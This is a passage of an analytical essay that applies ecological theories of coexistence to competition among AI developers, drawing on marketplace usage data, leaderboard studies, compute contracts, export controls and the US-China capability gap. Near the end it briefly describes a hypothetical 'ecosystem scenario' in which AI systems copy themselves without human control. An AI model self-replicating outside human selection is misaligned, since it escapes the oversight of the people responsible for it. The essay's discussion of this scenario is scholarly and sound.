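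Secrecy can help preserve a lead. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's stock-market filing as saying that the company will lose to its rivals unless AI can eventually take over developing new models. If one developer automated this work well before the others, its lead could grow long enough to produce the sudden victory in Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model. Anthropic says its systems cannot yet design and develop their own successors autonomously.

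### What helps followers catch up

Followers can save money by copying published methods. Grogan's main example is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025. It matched OpenAI's o1 reasoning model at a reported training cost of less than $6 million, which excludes earlier experiments. One of its methods was to activate only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) at a time. DeepSeek published its methods, so other developers could use them too.

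Grogan concluded in March 2026 that training large models no longer gave companies a lasting advantage. Anthropic's rapid growth in the following months is evidence against the stronger version of this claim. Customers can still pay for a newer capability even when an existing one is cheap to copy.

Open weights, meaning model files that anyone can download and run, help followers even more. Xu and colleagues cite a count of more than 150,000 published models derived from Alibaba's Qwen family. A developer cannot recall downloaded copies, so they can outlast the company, but it can stop releasing the weights of new models. Meta made its Llama models widely available through 2025 but did not release downloadable weights for Muse Spark. The best open-weight models are also still some months behind the leading closed ones.

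Openness can even help one technology take over. JVC shared its VHS home video format with several major competitors, while Sony promoted its rival format, Betamax, without major partners. This helped VHS gain an early lead, and Sony eventually withdrew Betamax. Customers could then buy machines from many companies, but only in one format. Similarly, if many developers built on Qwen, there could be more independent suppliers but less variety among their models.

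Falling prices shorten the time a developer can charge extra for a new capability. *The moat is moot* (Nicolas, 2026) cites estimates that the price of a given level of capability falls by a factor of 10 to 13 each year. At the lower rate, a service that costs $10 today would cost about $3.20 in six months. Nicolas argues that a developer can still profit by staying ahead, even though each of its models soon becomes a commodity. Lower prices for last year's capabilities make it easier to enter the market, but an entrant that wants to train a frontier model must still fund the training.

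Diminishing returns to scale would do more to close the gap, because a larger training budget would then buy a smaller advantage. Grogan notes that GPT-4 cost more than ten times as much to train as GPT-3, but raised the score on a broad knowledge test only from about 70 to 86 per cent. That comparison understates the progress, because no model can score above 100 per cent and the share of wrong answers fell by more than half. Mowshowitz (2026) also reports, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, that METR saw no strong diminishing returns that would stop progress at Anthropic from accelerating further. Even if returns eventually diminish, a developer with more compute could keep its advantage for years before they level off.

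## How users divide their demand among AI models

The advantages of size decide a market only if most customers want the same thing. If programmers, translators and role-players want different things from a model, several developers can each lead in a different use. Much of the evidence comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives programmers access to hundreds of models through one connection. OpenRouter measures use in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

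### Changing leaders and separate uses

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) combined OpenRouter's figures with records of companies that use AI through Microsoft's Azure cloud. During 2025, the number of models that had appeared on OpenRouter rose from 253 to 651, and the number of developers rose from 43 to 85. Most of the new developers released open-weight models. The number of developers with closed models stayed at ten from April onward.

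The leaders changed often. Anthropic, Google and xAI each had the largest share of tokens at some point in 2025. The ten most-used models in December processed about 60 per cent of all tokens, but none of them had existed in February. Developers stayed in the top ten longer than individual models did. In *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026) analysed OpenRouter's records up to April 2026 and found that, on average, 35 per cent of the ten highest-earning models were still in the top ten 12 weeks later, compared with 80 per cent of the top ten developers.

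Different companies also led in different uses. In late 2025, Google led in just over half of the 12 uses that Demirer and colleagues tracked. Programmers had preferred Anthropic's models until xAI released Grok Code Fast 1.

Most individual uses were more concentrated than the market as a whole, as niche partitioning would predict. Suppose two developers split each of two equally large uses 80 to 20. If each developer leads in one use, they each have half of the whole market, whereas a developer that leads in both has 80 per cent of it.

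The uses also required different levels of ability. On an index that combines several tests, the models people used for programming averaged 0.51 and those for translation 0.32. The best available model scored above 0.7, which means many customers chose weaker, cheaper models.

### Tokens and dollars

Open-weight models cost about 90 per cent less than closed models with the same test scores, according to Demirer and colleagues. Even so, their chart shows open models with less than half of all tokens throughout 2025. The share rose from about 25 per cent in January to 45 per cent in August and fell back to 25 per cent by December, although they describe it as consistently less than 30 per cent. They suggest that the tests may not measure some qualities customers value, or that customers may distrust open models because of privacy, weaker brands or limited support.

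Open models have since gained ground. They processed 56 per cent of tokens on a second marketplace, Vercel's AI Gateway, in August 2026, according to Kitson's (2026) *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*. Chinese models, many of them open, processed 111 trillion of the 210 trillion tokens on OpenRouter in the week to 22 November 2026, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter*.

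Spending followed a different pattern. Borri and colleagues found that in April 2026 open models processed 48 per cent of OpenRouter's tokens but earned only 15 per cent of the money. They also measured concentration by adding up the squares of all the developers' market shares. Four equal developers would give 4 × 0.25², or 0.25, and dividing 1 by this figure gives back the number 4. The same calculation turns their results into an equivalent number of equal developers:

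| Measure of market share | Start of 2024 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 6.6 | 9.0 |
| Spending | 5.0 | 2.9 |

OpenRouter's market therefore became more plural when measured by tokens but less plural when measured by spending. Spending probably matters more for how many developers can stay at the frontier, because revenue helps pay for training the next model.

A developer can lose market share even as use of its models grows. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) estimates that closed models from the top four US developers fell from 64 to 23 per cent of OpenRouter's tokens between January 2025 and July 2026, while their weekly use rose from 0.34 trillion to 13.2 trillion tokens.

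### Which models replace each other

Two models compete strongly if customers readily switch between them. In a student paper, *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market*, Lisk (2026) estimated this switching from 27 weeks of data on prices and use. If the price of one open product rose by 10 per cent, use of another open product would rise by about 1.3 per cent, but use of a closed product by only about 0.08 per cent. Similarly, a price rise for a closed product would increase use of other closed products more than use of open ones. Open and closed models therefore seem to compete much less with each other than with models of their own kind.

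The ratio is about 15 to 1, but its exact value is uncertain. The prices of individual models hardly changed, so Lisk had to combine each developer's models into broad tiers, such as flagship and value. The calculation also assumed that the total market was twice the size of OpenRouter's. Assuming a somewhat smaller market gave a similar ratio, but assuming one three times the size of OpenRouter's gave impossible results. The estimate covers only switching in response to price, and customers may cross the divide more readily for a better model.

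New models displace old ones quickly. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, followed OpenRouter's models from February 2024 to October 2026. After its launch period, a typical frontier version lost half of its share of spending within 12 weeks. It lost about 96 per cent within a year, although the version itself had not changed. They explain the decline with a formula:

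yearly rate of decline = θ(1 − s)g

Here s is the version's market share, g is how much its rivals' ability grows in a year, and θ is how strongly customers respond to ability. If θ is 2, g is 1 and s is close to zero, the version keeps e⁻², or about 14 per cent, of its original share after a year. Zhang and colleagues compare this decline to the Red Queen race. The decline resembles the escalating form of that race, so it does not keep old versions in use.

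How quickly frontier versions lost share depended on the task. They lost half their share of programming in nine weeks and half their share of role-play in 29 weeks. Their share of translation did not measurably decline. Programmers also responded most strongly to ability.

The studies disagree about which models gain the use that an older model loses. Demirer and colleagues found that when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by almost as much as use of the new model rose, with little effect on other developers' models. Google's cheap and fast Gemini 2.0 Flash seemed to attract new use without taking it from any popular model. Both cases suggest separate niches. But Zhang and colleagues attribute about four-fifths of a version's loss in its first year to newer models from rivals and only 14 per cent to newer models from the same developer.

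The findings differ partly because Demirer and colleagues looked at the 20 days before and after each launch, while customers typically take weeks to move to another model. They also differ because the main calculation by Zhang and colleagues assumes that a new model takes share from all others in proportion to their size. When Zhang and colleagues allowed a developer's models to be closer substitutes for one another, the portion of the loss due to the developer's own newer models rose to 36 per cent, but rivals still accounted for 79 per cent. (The figures add up to more than 100 because other changes partly offset the loss.) Customers may therefore try a developer's next model first, but developers still lose customers to rivals.

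### Customers that use several models

Multi-homing, or using more than one model, could support several developers if customers choose the best model for each task, but some customers may only be trying out alternatives. On Azure, the share of firms that used more than one model in a month rose from about 25 per cent in mid-2023 to almost 50 per cent in mid-2025. Most of these firms still relied on a single model for more than 90 per cent of their usage. Demirer and colleagues interpret this pattern as experimentation.

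The average OpenRouter account had used more than five models, and 70 per cent of accounts had used at least two providers. But in April 2026, only 36 per cent of the applications built on OpenRouter used two or more models, a slightly smaller share than in 2025. Borri and colleagues found that the typical application sent all of its tokens to one model.

Even light multi-homing makes it easier for customers to leave a leading developer, because those that have already tested a rival can switch sooner. But customers can leave smaller developers just as quickly, so multi-homing weakens lock-in without protecting any developer's share of demand.

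### A contest with one scoreboard

Different kinds of demand cannot keep AI models diverse if every developer builds the same model. Public rankings might encourage this by giving all developers the same target. Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, analyse the problem as a game in which each developer divides its investment among abilities such as coding and mathematics. The payoff for developer i is

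average over rivals j of Σ wₖσ(θᵢₖ − θⱼₖ) − cost of investment

Here θᵢₖ is developer i's level in ability k, and wₖ is the weight of that ability in the ranking. The function σ converts the gap between two developers into the probability that one beats the other in a comparison.

Suppose two developers compete in coding and mathematics, which count equally. For both developers, investing x in either ability raises its level to ln(1 + x), and each unit invested costs 1/18. Both do best by investing 1.25 in each ability, because the return on a little more investment in either is then ½ × ¼ × 1/2.25 = 1/18 per unit, which equals the cost. The two models therefore end up identical. Raman and colleagues prove that developers with similar production methods also end up with similar models, provided the outcome is not too sensitive to small changes.

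Comparative advantage can keep developers different. In an example from the paper, one developer gets only a quarter as much from investing in mathematics, and the other gets only a quarter as much from investing in coding. Each invests one unit in its stronger subject and nothing in its weaker one, because a small first investment there would return only half the amount invested. Each developer wins two-thirds of the comparisons in its stronger subject and one-third in its weaker one.

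Developers can use different methods and still produce similar models. In another example, two developers invest in completely different inputs, but both inputs mainly improve the ability that counts for 65 per cent of the score, so the two models have almost the same balance of abilities. The game resembles Blotto, except that diminishing returns allow each developer to settle on a fixed plan. Developers in the game cannot go bankrupt, so it can explain why models differ but not whether their developers survive.

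Raman and colleagues used scores from March 2024 to September 2026 on LM Arena, a leaderboard where people choose between two models' answers. They took each developer's best model, removed the effects of its overall strength and of differences between the eight categories, and compared what remained.

The developers had no common profile of relative strengths across categories; on average, two developers' profiles were about as similar as chance would produce. Google and Meta were in one cluster, relatively strong in creative writing and weak in coding and mathematics, while OpenAI and Anthropic were in another. Most of these relative strengths fluctuated, but 29 of the 104 combinations of developer and category stayed on the same side of average in every quarter.

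Overall performance converged at the same time, with the gap between the top model and the tenth shrinking by 53 per cent between July 2024 and September 2026. A developer that was 10 points further behind in a category improved by about 4.8 points more with its next release. Use also spread across developers. On OpenRouter, the effective number of developers, meaning the number of equally used developers that would give the same concentration of tokens, grew 2.7-fold between January 2025 and August 2026.

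In coexistence theory's terms, the shrinking gap is an equalizing change, which by itself only slows exclusion. Distinct strengths could stabilize the market, but they grew and then shrank, so the models may be starting to overlap more. Raman and colleagues caution that their data do not show that leaderboards caused these patterns, and that differences in scores may not matter much to users.

### Specialists and general models

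A specialist model is safe from a general one only if the trade-off between tasks is severe. The evidence for such a trade-off in ability alone is weak. Demirer and colleagues found that scores on different tests were highly correlated. Zhang and colleagues summarized each model's ability in a single number and found that an advantage of one standard deviation multiplied a model's share of use by about 15. The effect was 10 per cent smaller when they measured ability only from knowledge tests, and 30 per cent smaller when they used only tests of multi-step tasks. They would expect a reduction of this kind simply from using fewer questions.

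However, these correlations could hide a trade-off. A developer with a larger training budget can build a model that is better at everything, even if each developer has to give up some coding ability to improve its model's writing. A single score also cannot identify a specialist, because a model that is excellent at law and poor elsewhere would score as average. LM Arena's separate categories avoid this problem but only show relative strengths, and a model that is weaker at mathematics than at other subjects can still beat most of its rivals at mathematics.

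The trade-off between ability and price is clearer. In the data from Demirer and colleagues, a model's price was about 4 per cent higher for each extra point on a 100-point scale of ability. Gemini 2.0 Flash was much less able than the best models but won many users because it was fast and cheap. xAI marketed Grok Code Fast 1 as a fast and cheap coding model, and it took the lead in programming. Translation requires less ability than programming, so price and ability together divide customers into groups that prefer different models.

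But this trade-off limits single models more than developers, which can sell both a powerful model and a cheap one. The 11 developers in Lisk's data accounted for 20 combinations of developer and tier, so many sold products in more than one tier. Price niches can therefore preserve several kinds of model without preserving several developers. These niches also shift over time. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the price of a model with given ability, speed and other features falls by about 71 per cent a year, so a cheap model must keep improving to hold its place.

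Models adapted for narrow purposes seem to have a small share of the market. Since mid-2024, between 3 and 19 per cent of OpenRouter's tokens have gone to models that Zhang and colleagues could not match to test results. Most were small models or versions that independent programmers had adapted. This group excludes specialized products from large developers, such as Grok Code Fast 1. Researchers could test the effect of specialization directly by training specialist and general models of the same size, price and speed, and comparing them on new tasks in the specialists' field.

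### Chatbots and large companies

OpenRouter's customers are unusually free to switch between models. Borri and colleagues estimate that the marketplace handled about 2 per cent of the world's AI tokens in spring 2026. Its traffic excludes the developers' own chatbots and the contracts that large companies negotiate directly.

On OpenRouter, customers choose a particular version of a model. ChatGPT users choose a product, and OpenAI can replace the model behind it without asking them to do anything. A popular chatbot can therefore keep its users through many generations of models, which protects the developer but not any particular version. Zhang and colleagues expect old versions to disappear from chatbots at least as quickly as from OpenRouter, but more slowly from large companies, which test a new version before switching.

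Many people use more than one chatbot. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports a survey in which 170 active users had used an average of 2.8 platforms, and only 18 per cent had used just one. ChatGPT was the most common, but its lead over Google's Gemini was smaller than web-traffic figures suggest, probably because the respondents knew more about technology than most people. As on Azure, the number of products people try does not show how they divide their use. Among 45 users of Claude, those who used more platforms tended to be less satisfied with it, which may mean they were looking for a replacement.

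Use by companies looks more concentrated than use on OpenRouter. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) cites estimates that Anthropic accounted for 32 per cent of companies' use of models through programming interfaces, OpenAI for 25 per cent and Google for 20 per cent. On OpenRouter, the largest supplier accounted for 19 per cent of tokens in July 2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on AI supply chains. But figures for companies vary with the source, as some come from firms in an investor's portfolio and others from payments on corporate cards.

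OpenRouter's figures have further weaknesses. Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) explain in *State of AI* that OpenRouter classifies uses from a sample of about 0.25 per cent of requests. The sample comes from customers who agreed to share data in return for a discount. Some customers let OpenRouter choose a model for them, so not every token reflects a user's preference. Marketplaces cannot count the use of open models that companies run on their own machines. Lambert (2026), in *How big is the open model economy today?*, calls all existing measurements of open-model adoption "incredibly imprecise".

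### Turnover without protection

A market can look diverse for a year and then become concentrated again. In late 2024, two DeepSeek models processed more than half of the tokens that went to open models on OpenRouter. By late 2025, no open model had more than about 25 per cent of those tokens, and Aubakirova and colleagues, who work at OpenRouter and the investment firm a16z, described the market as a "pluralistic mix". In early December 2026, one version of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash was processing about 78 trillion tokens a week, six times as many as the second-ranked model, also from DeepSeek, according to OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings*.

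The lead may change often because each developer has a niche that lets it recover. Developers may instead be almost equal, with the lead passing to whichever released a model most recently. In that case, nothing would protect a developer after a run of failures.

Competition may also be driving out weaker developers while market growth hides their decline. In Zhang and colleagues' data, the typical frontier version still on sale after a year had lost 91 per cent of its share of tokens, but its revenue had fallen by only 8 per cent because total spending on OpenRouter had grown about twelvefold. A developer could likewise survive on a shrinking share for years and run into trouble only when the market stopped growing.

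Researchers would need an equivalent of the invasion test to distinguish these explanations. They could follow developers whose share had fallen and see whether those shares tended to recover, after allowing for changes in ability and price. The catching-up that Raman and colleagues found can't serve as this test because it concerns scores rather than use. Their analysis also covers only the 12 developers with enough releases, so it would miss a developer that fell behind and stopped releasing models.

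## Supply ties and national borders among AI developers

An AI developer often cannot leave its suppliers, even though its own customers can leave within weeks. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) describes this contrast for Anthropic. Suppliers may have reasons to keep a developer in business, much as cross-feeding bacteria can benefit from a partner's survival, but they may also decide which developers survive. National borders could protect weaker developers by keeping stronger foreign ones from serving local customers.

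| Tie | Who depends on whom | Cost of replacing the supplier | Does the supplier gain if the dependant survives? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer rents chips from a cloud company | Both, but the developer more urgently | High | Usually |
| A developer leases chips that the chip maker finances | Both | High | Yes, unless the developer stops paying |
| A company builds on open weights | Mostly one-way | Low while several developers release weights | Only indirectly |
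| A developer trains on a rival's outputs | One-way | Depends on access to similar models | No, because the two compete |

### Compute suppliers

Anthropic rents most of its chips from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports that all three have also invested in Anthropic, use its models and sell competing AI products. Anthropic warns in the prospectus for its stock-market listing that the three companies could "prioritize their own compute needs".

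The suppliers depend on developers too. OpenAI and Anthropic account for 89 per cent of the $1.57 trillion in signed computing contracts, including optional capacity, counted in AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026). All of Oracle's share, about $300 billion, comes from OpenAI. City AM's *Anthropic files for IPO as race with OpenAI heats up* reports that cloud companies also sell Claude and GPT models to their own customers. But a developer cannot serve anyone without chips, while a cloud company that loses a developer can look for another customer to use its capacity.

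Leaving a supplier is expensive. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic must pay Google at least $121.3 billion, Amazon $110 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion, even if it never uses the capacity. The payments fall due only as the suppliers deliver. Anthropic can partly cancel another $218 billion of contracts, according to AIStockWire. It also buys capacity from SpaceX, which owns the rival developer xAI, in deals that Forlini puts at up to $120.5 billion through 2029.

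Anthropic has spent years building software that moves work between chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, so that no single supplier is indispensable. But about $400 billion of its commitments involve Google's chips, known as TPUs, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. OpenAI plans to buy TPUs as well, and Oracle will rent them out. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures most of the chips for all four suppliers.

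Sharing suppliers can make developers safer or more fragile. Suppose two chip suppliers each have an independent 10 per cent chance of failing. If two developers each rely on a different supplier, the chance of losing both developers is 1 per cent. If both developers use both suppliers and can survive on either, that chance stays at 1 per cent, and each developer's risk falls from 10 to 1 per cent. But if both developers need both suppliers, the chance of losing both developers rises to 19 per cent.

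### When a supplier keeps a rival alive

Suppose a developer earns $40 billion a year and pays half of it to a cloud company, which makes $6 billion in profit from the rent. The cloud company also sells its own model and keeps 40 per cent of the revenue as profit. If the developer failed and nobody else rented the chips it had used, the cloud company would have to win $15 billion, or 37.5 per cent, of the developer's business to make up for the lost profit. If another tenant took the chips immediately, the cloud company would lose no rent, and any customers it won would add to its profit. A shortage of chips therefore weakens a supplier's reason to protect any particular developer.

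Owning shares strengthens that reason. Grogan reports that Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic and valued its stake at $60.6 billion by February 2026. Amazon would lose that value if Anthropic failed, even if it could rent the chips to others. In November 2026, Google, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and a partner company of TSMC agreed to buy another $26 billion of Anthropic shares, according to the Chinese business report *谷歌、英伟达等七家公司承诺向Anthropic投资260亿美元* (每经网, 2026).

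But suppliers offer more support to a developer that is succeeding. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to Anthropic's revenue targets. The chip company Broadcom will lend Anthropic up to $42 billion at 9 per cent interest, rising to 13 per cent for loans made while Anthropic is in breach of the agreement. According to *Broadcom will lend Anthropic up to $42bn to lease its AI chips* (Dina, 2026), the loan could cover about a third of a five-year chip lease, but some defaults could make much of the lease payable at once. A shrinking developer could therefore receive less money and face higher costs, which is a form of positive frequency dependence.

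Fixed bills have a similar effect. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic's compute costs fell relative to its revenue, from about 200 per cent in the first half of 2025 to 55 per cent a year later. Revenue had grown faster than the cost of capacity that Anthropic had already agreed to buy. If revenue fell, the same commitments would take up a larger share of it. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on compute and had $11.6 billion in revenue. With half that revenue and the same bill, compute would have taken 97 per cent of it.

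These investments do not amount to fusion. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) discloses that the company's strategic business partners mainly hold non-voting shares and that its founders will control 50.1 per cent of the votes on most shareholder matters. Amazon has also capped its stake at 12 per cent. But a supplier without votes can still pressure a developer by raising prices or delaying chips.

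### Vertical integration

Companies can reduce their dependence by taking over more of the supply chain. Google designs TPUs with Broadcom, runs a cloud business and trains its own Gemini models. It can profit from a rival's growth by renting it chips, and would still have its own models if that rival failed. Nvidia may be expanding from chips into models. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* describes reports that it is developing open models that would compete with its customers. Nvidia also backs some of the debt that OpenAI uses to build data centres, and OpenAI buys Nvidia chips in return.

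Anthropic is trying to depend less on the cloud companies by arranging its own data centres. Its partners will find the sites and power and run the buildings, and Anthropic will lease the computing equipment. This gives Anthropic more control but not independence, since Broadcom, Google and Amazon may provide finance.

When the bacteria in one cross-feeding experiment became self-sufficient again, their former partners died out. Vertical integration poses a similar risk to diversity among AI developers. A company that can make its own chips, run its own cloud and train its own models needs other developers less, while developers without their own chips still need it.

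### Models built from other models

A company that builds on open weights avoids the cost of training a model from scratch, much as a cell saves resources by losing a Black Queen function. But the company has to work with a less advanced model. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, the best open-weight models have been an average of four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026.

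Downloaded weights keep working, but they fall behind without new releases. If every developer stopped releasing weights and closed models kept improving at the same pace, the four-month gap would grow to 16 months within a year. Meta did not release the weights of Muse Spark, which shows that a major supplier can stop. Companies can switch to another family of models while alternatives exist. But Grogan notes that the leading open reasoning models come mostly from Chinese institutions, so a change of policy in China could affect many of them at once.

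A company that releases open weights usually gets no direct payment, but it can still benefit if its models help sell something else. Nvidia, for example, would have a reason to give models away, because people need chips to run them.

A developer can also train its model on another model's outputs, a method called distillation. In January 2025, DeepSeek used answers from its R1 model to train smaller models based on the open weights of Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama. Developers of closed models object when rivals do this to them. Their outputs are the product they sell, not waste like the acetate that feeds a neighbouring bacterium, and the resulting model may take their customers, so they have good reason to cut off access. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) lists a crackdown on distillation among the pressures on Chinese developers, along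 with export controls and their still-developing chip technology.

### The gap between Chinese and American models

Every model at the frontier of Epoch AI's capabilities index since 2023 has come from the United States. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months. In May 2026, CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind. By late November, Ahmed was reporting that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind.

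Other measures make the gap look much smaller. Caixin Global (2026) reports that Stanford's AI Index put it at 2.7 per cent in April. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6 per cent in June, down from 9 per cent in May. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state-owned China Daily, put it at about 3 per cent in October. These figures can all be consistent with a gap of several months. If the leading score on a test rises from 80 to 84 in eight months, a model eight months behind scores only about 5 per cent lower.

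The result also depends on the task. In July 2026, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 outperformed Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in front-end coding tests (Axios, *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next*, 2026). But British and American government testers found it well below the newest frontier models at hacking tasks (UK AISI and CAISI, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Both American companies have released stronger models since then.

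The blogger scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that even a gap in months depends on the method. Suppose American models score 143 in January and 148 in June, and a Chinese model scores 145 in September. The gap is eight months if measured from the January model and three months if measured from the June model. A straight line between the two American scores reaches 145 in March, which gives a gap of six months.

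A gap measured in months can also shrink because the leaders are improving faster. Epoch AI equates the four-month gap between open and closed models with about 8 points on its index, which implies progress of roughly 24 points a year. *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* cites an earlier pace of about 15 points a year, at which the same 8 points would have been a gap of more than six months.

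### Export controls and protected markets

Separation can both help and hurt a weaker competitor. In the Lotka–Volterra example with carrying capacities of 100 and 80, the weaker species dies out when the competition coefficient is 0.9. If a border reduced the coefficient to 0.6, it would survive. But if export controls also cut its capacity from 80 to 50, it would still die out, because the coefficient would have to be below 0.5 for it to survive.

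American export controls limit Chinese developers' supply of advanced chips, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offers its products in mainland China, which leaves more customers for local companies. Several Chinese developers have done well under these conditions so far. When Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, CAISI noted that a growing number of Chinese companies were reaching the level of China's best models.

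It is hard to tell how much of the gap with American models is due to export controls, because Epoch AI's comparison starts in 2023, after the first major controls of October 2022. The controls may also have encouraged different methods. Bloomberg Intelligence describes American developers as using plentiful Nvidia chips to maximize performance, and Chinese developers as taking a leaner approach. That difference may not last, because DeepSeek has published its methods.

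The border also protects one side more than the other. Chinese open models compete freely in much of the world and have won a large share of use on OpenRouter, helped by their low prices. In CAISI's tests, DeepSeek V4 was more cost-efficient on five of seven benchmarks than GPT-5.4 mini, the most cost-competitive American model in the comparison.

### National programmes and government purchasing

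*Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* argues that national differences will produce different models. In its theory, each country or institution judges AI systems on capability, trust, affordability and compliance with local needs, including language and data rules. Suppose a foreign model leads a local one by 0.2 in capability, trails it by 0.4 in compliance, and is otherwise equal. A start-up that gives capability a weight of 0.45 and compliance a weight of 0.10 would prefer the foreign model, because it gains 0.09 from capability and loses 0.04 from compliance. A bank with weights of 0.20 and 0.30 would prefer the local model, because the foreign one would gain 0.04 and lose 0.12.

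The paper leaves estimating the real weights to future work. A foreign developer can also reduce its disadvantage by storing data locally and training its model on the local language. Open weights make this even easier, since a government can run a foreign model on its own machines. Grogan argues that a government that holds the weights has control without depending on a vendor. But a government does not need a local developer to have this independence.

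National AI programmes that serve local needs differ in how much variety they add. Swiss public institutions trained a new base model, Apertus, from scratch and released it in 2025. Singapore's national programme built a version of SEA-LION, its model for Southeast Asian languages, on Alibaba's existing Qwen model.

Governments can also keep several suppliers in business by buying from all of them. In July 2025, the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Since $200 million is less than 4 per cent of what Anthropic spent on compute in the second quarter of 2026, such contracts would do little to keep a struggling developer at the frontier, though they could matter more to a small specialist.

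A government can also withdraw its support. Grogan describes how the United States designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in early 2026 and excluded it from government contracts. A California court found a parallel designation unconstitutional in August, but a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation in September. Anthropic's revenue still grew rapidly that year, which shows that a developer with many other customers can survive losing a government as a customer.

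### What crosses the border

In the rock-paper-scissors simulations, separation preserved diversity only below a certain level of mobility. In AI, mobility depends on what is moving. Governments can block chip shipments and keep foreign services out of their markets, but anyone can copy open weights across the world the day they are released, and published methods spread just as easily. Borders therefore seem more likely to preserve separate developers than differences between their models.

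The crackdown on distillation could help test this. If Chinese models' mistakes became less like those of American models as access became harder, that would suggest that contact had been making the models alike. Researchers would have to compare models of similar ability, because a model that falls behind makes different mistakes simply by making more of them.

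## Whether ecological mechanisms carry over to AI systems

AI systems differ from organisms in ways that could make the ecological mechanisms stronger, weaker or irrelevant. Developers can copy a model in minutes, adopt a rival's methods and redesign a product from scratch. Companies and AI systems may also plan ahead, attack deliberately or agree to merge.

### Copying, imitation and redesign

A developer can run as many copies of a model as its chips allow, and every copy starts with everything the original learned. This speeds up competitive exclusion. Hutchinson's plankton coexisted partly because the seasons changed before any species could exclude the others, and fast copying leaves less time for conditions to change. Fast copying also weakens the protection that distance gives competitors, because a winning model can appear in every data centre at once instead of spreading from neighbour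 to neighbour.

Copying protects rare AI models from dying out by chance. In a finite rock-paper-scissors population, a lost type cannot return by itself. A developer, however, can store an unused model and run it again when conditions suit it, much as a plant can survive as buried seed. But someone has to keep the file and have a reason to run it, and an old model may no longer be good enough to compete.

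When competitors imitate each other, their fitness becomes more equal, but their niches also overlap more. Suppose two developers have a niche overlap of 0.6 and a fitness ratio of 1.25, so both persist. Each then copies the other's best features, which raises the overlap to 0.92. They now coexist only if the fitness ratio is below 1/0.92, or about 1.09. Both survive if imitation has also reduced the ratio to 1.05, but if the ratio has fallen only to 1.12, the weaker developer disappears, even though its fitness is closer to its rival's than before.

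Niche partitioning depends on trade-offs that no competitor can escape, but redesign could let AI systems escape them. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, points out that evolving AI systems could inherit acquired traits and improve by design, without waiting for useful random mutations. In Lenski's flasks, *E. coli* faced a trade-off between growing fast on glucose and switching quickly to acetate. An engineer facing a similar trade-off could put two specialized models behind one interface and sell them as a generalist.

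Redesign also weakens mutual dependence. A bacterium that has lost ten functions is unlikely to regain them all in time to survive without its partners, but a company with enough money can plan a replacement for each supplier. In an arms race, redesign could help preserve variety by letting defenders respond before one type of attacker takes over, but it could also help an attacker find a method that no existing defence can stop.

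### Breeding and natural selection

*Evolvable AI*, by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, distinguishes two scenarios, which the philosopher Boudry discusses in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* In a breeder scenario, people decide which AI systems to copy. In an ecosystem scenario, systems reproduce without human control, and those that copy themselves most successfully spread.

Tierra, a simulation in which small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time, is a contained example of the ecosystem scenario. It produced parasites, arms races and frequency-dependent selection, although nobody had set these as goals. Boudry thinks the Darwin Gödel Machine, which uses a language model to rewrite programming agents, looks more like breeding. People chose the coding tests that largely decide which agents have descendants.

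Boudry argues that having many breeders favours diversity. People bred dogs for different traits, and users, companies and regulators want different things from AI. These differing demands could keep AI systems varied even if rare types have no advantage. But this works only while the demands differ, and developers that all aim for the top of the same ranking select for the same traits.

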